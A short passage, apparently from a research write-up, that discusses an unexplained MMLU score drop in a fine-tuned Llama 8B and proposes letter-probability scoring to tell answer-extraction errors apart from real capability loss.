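The 8.6-point MMLU drop in the warm Llama 8B remains unexplained. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more prone to losing capabilities during fine-tuning. But they scored MMLU by matching text patterns, and a small model that had learned to chat might have left out the option letter or put it where the pattern would miss it. The model's stable GSM8K score makes this formatting explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because GSM8K answers are numbers and need a different pattern.

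The most informative test would score the original and warm Llama 8B by their letter probabilities, averaged over all rotations of the options. Each reply's first words would be supplied so that a letter comes next. If the gap nearly disappears, the warm model can still identify the right options, and reading its written responses would show whether the extraction rule missed correct answers or the model made errors while writing. If a gap of about 8 points remains, neither the extraction rule nor a simple letter preference can be the cause. Researchers would then have to ask the warm model the same questions in a plainer form and let it reason before answering, before calling the drop a capability loss.
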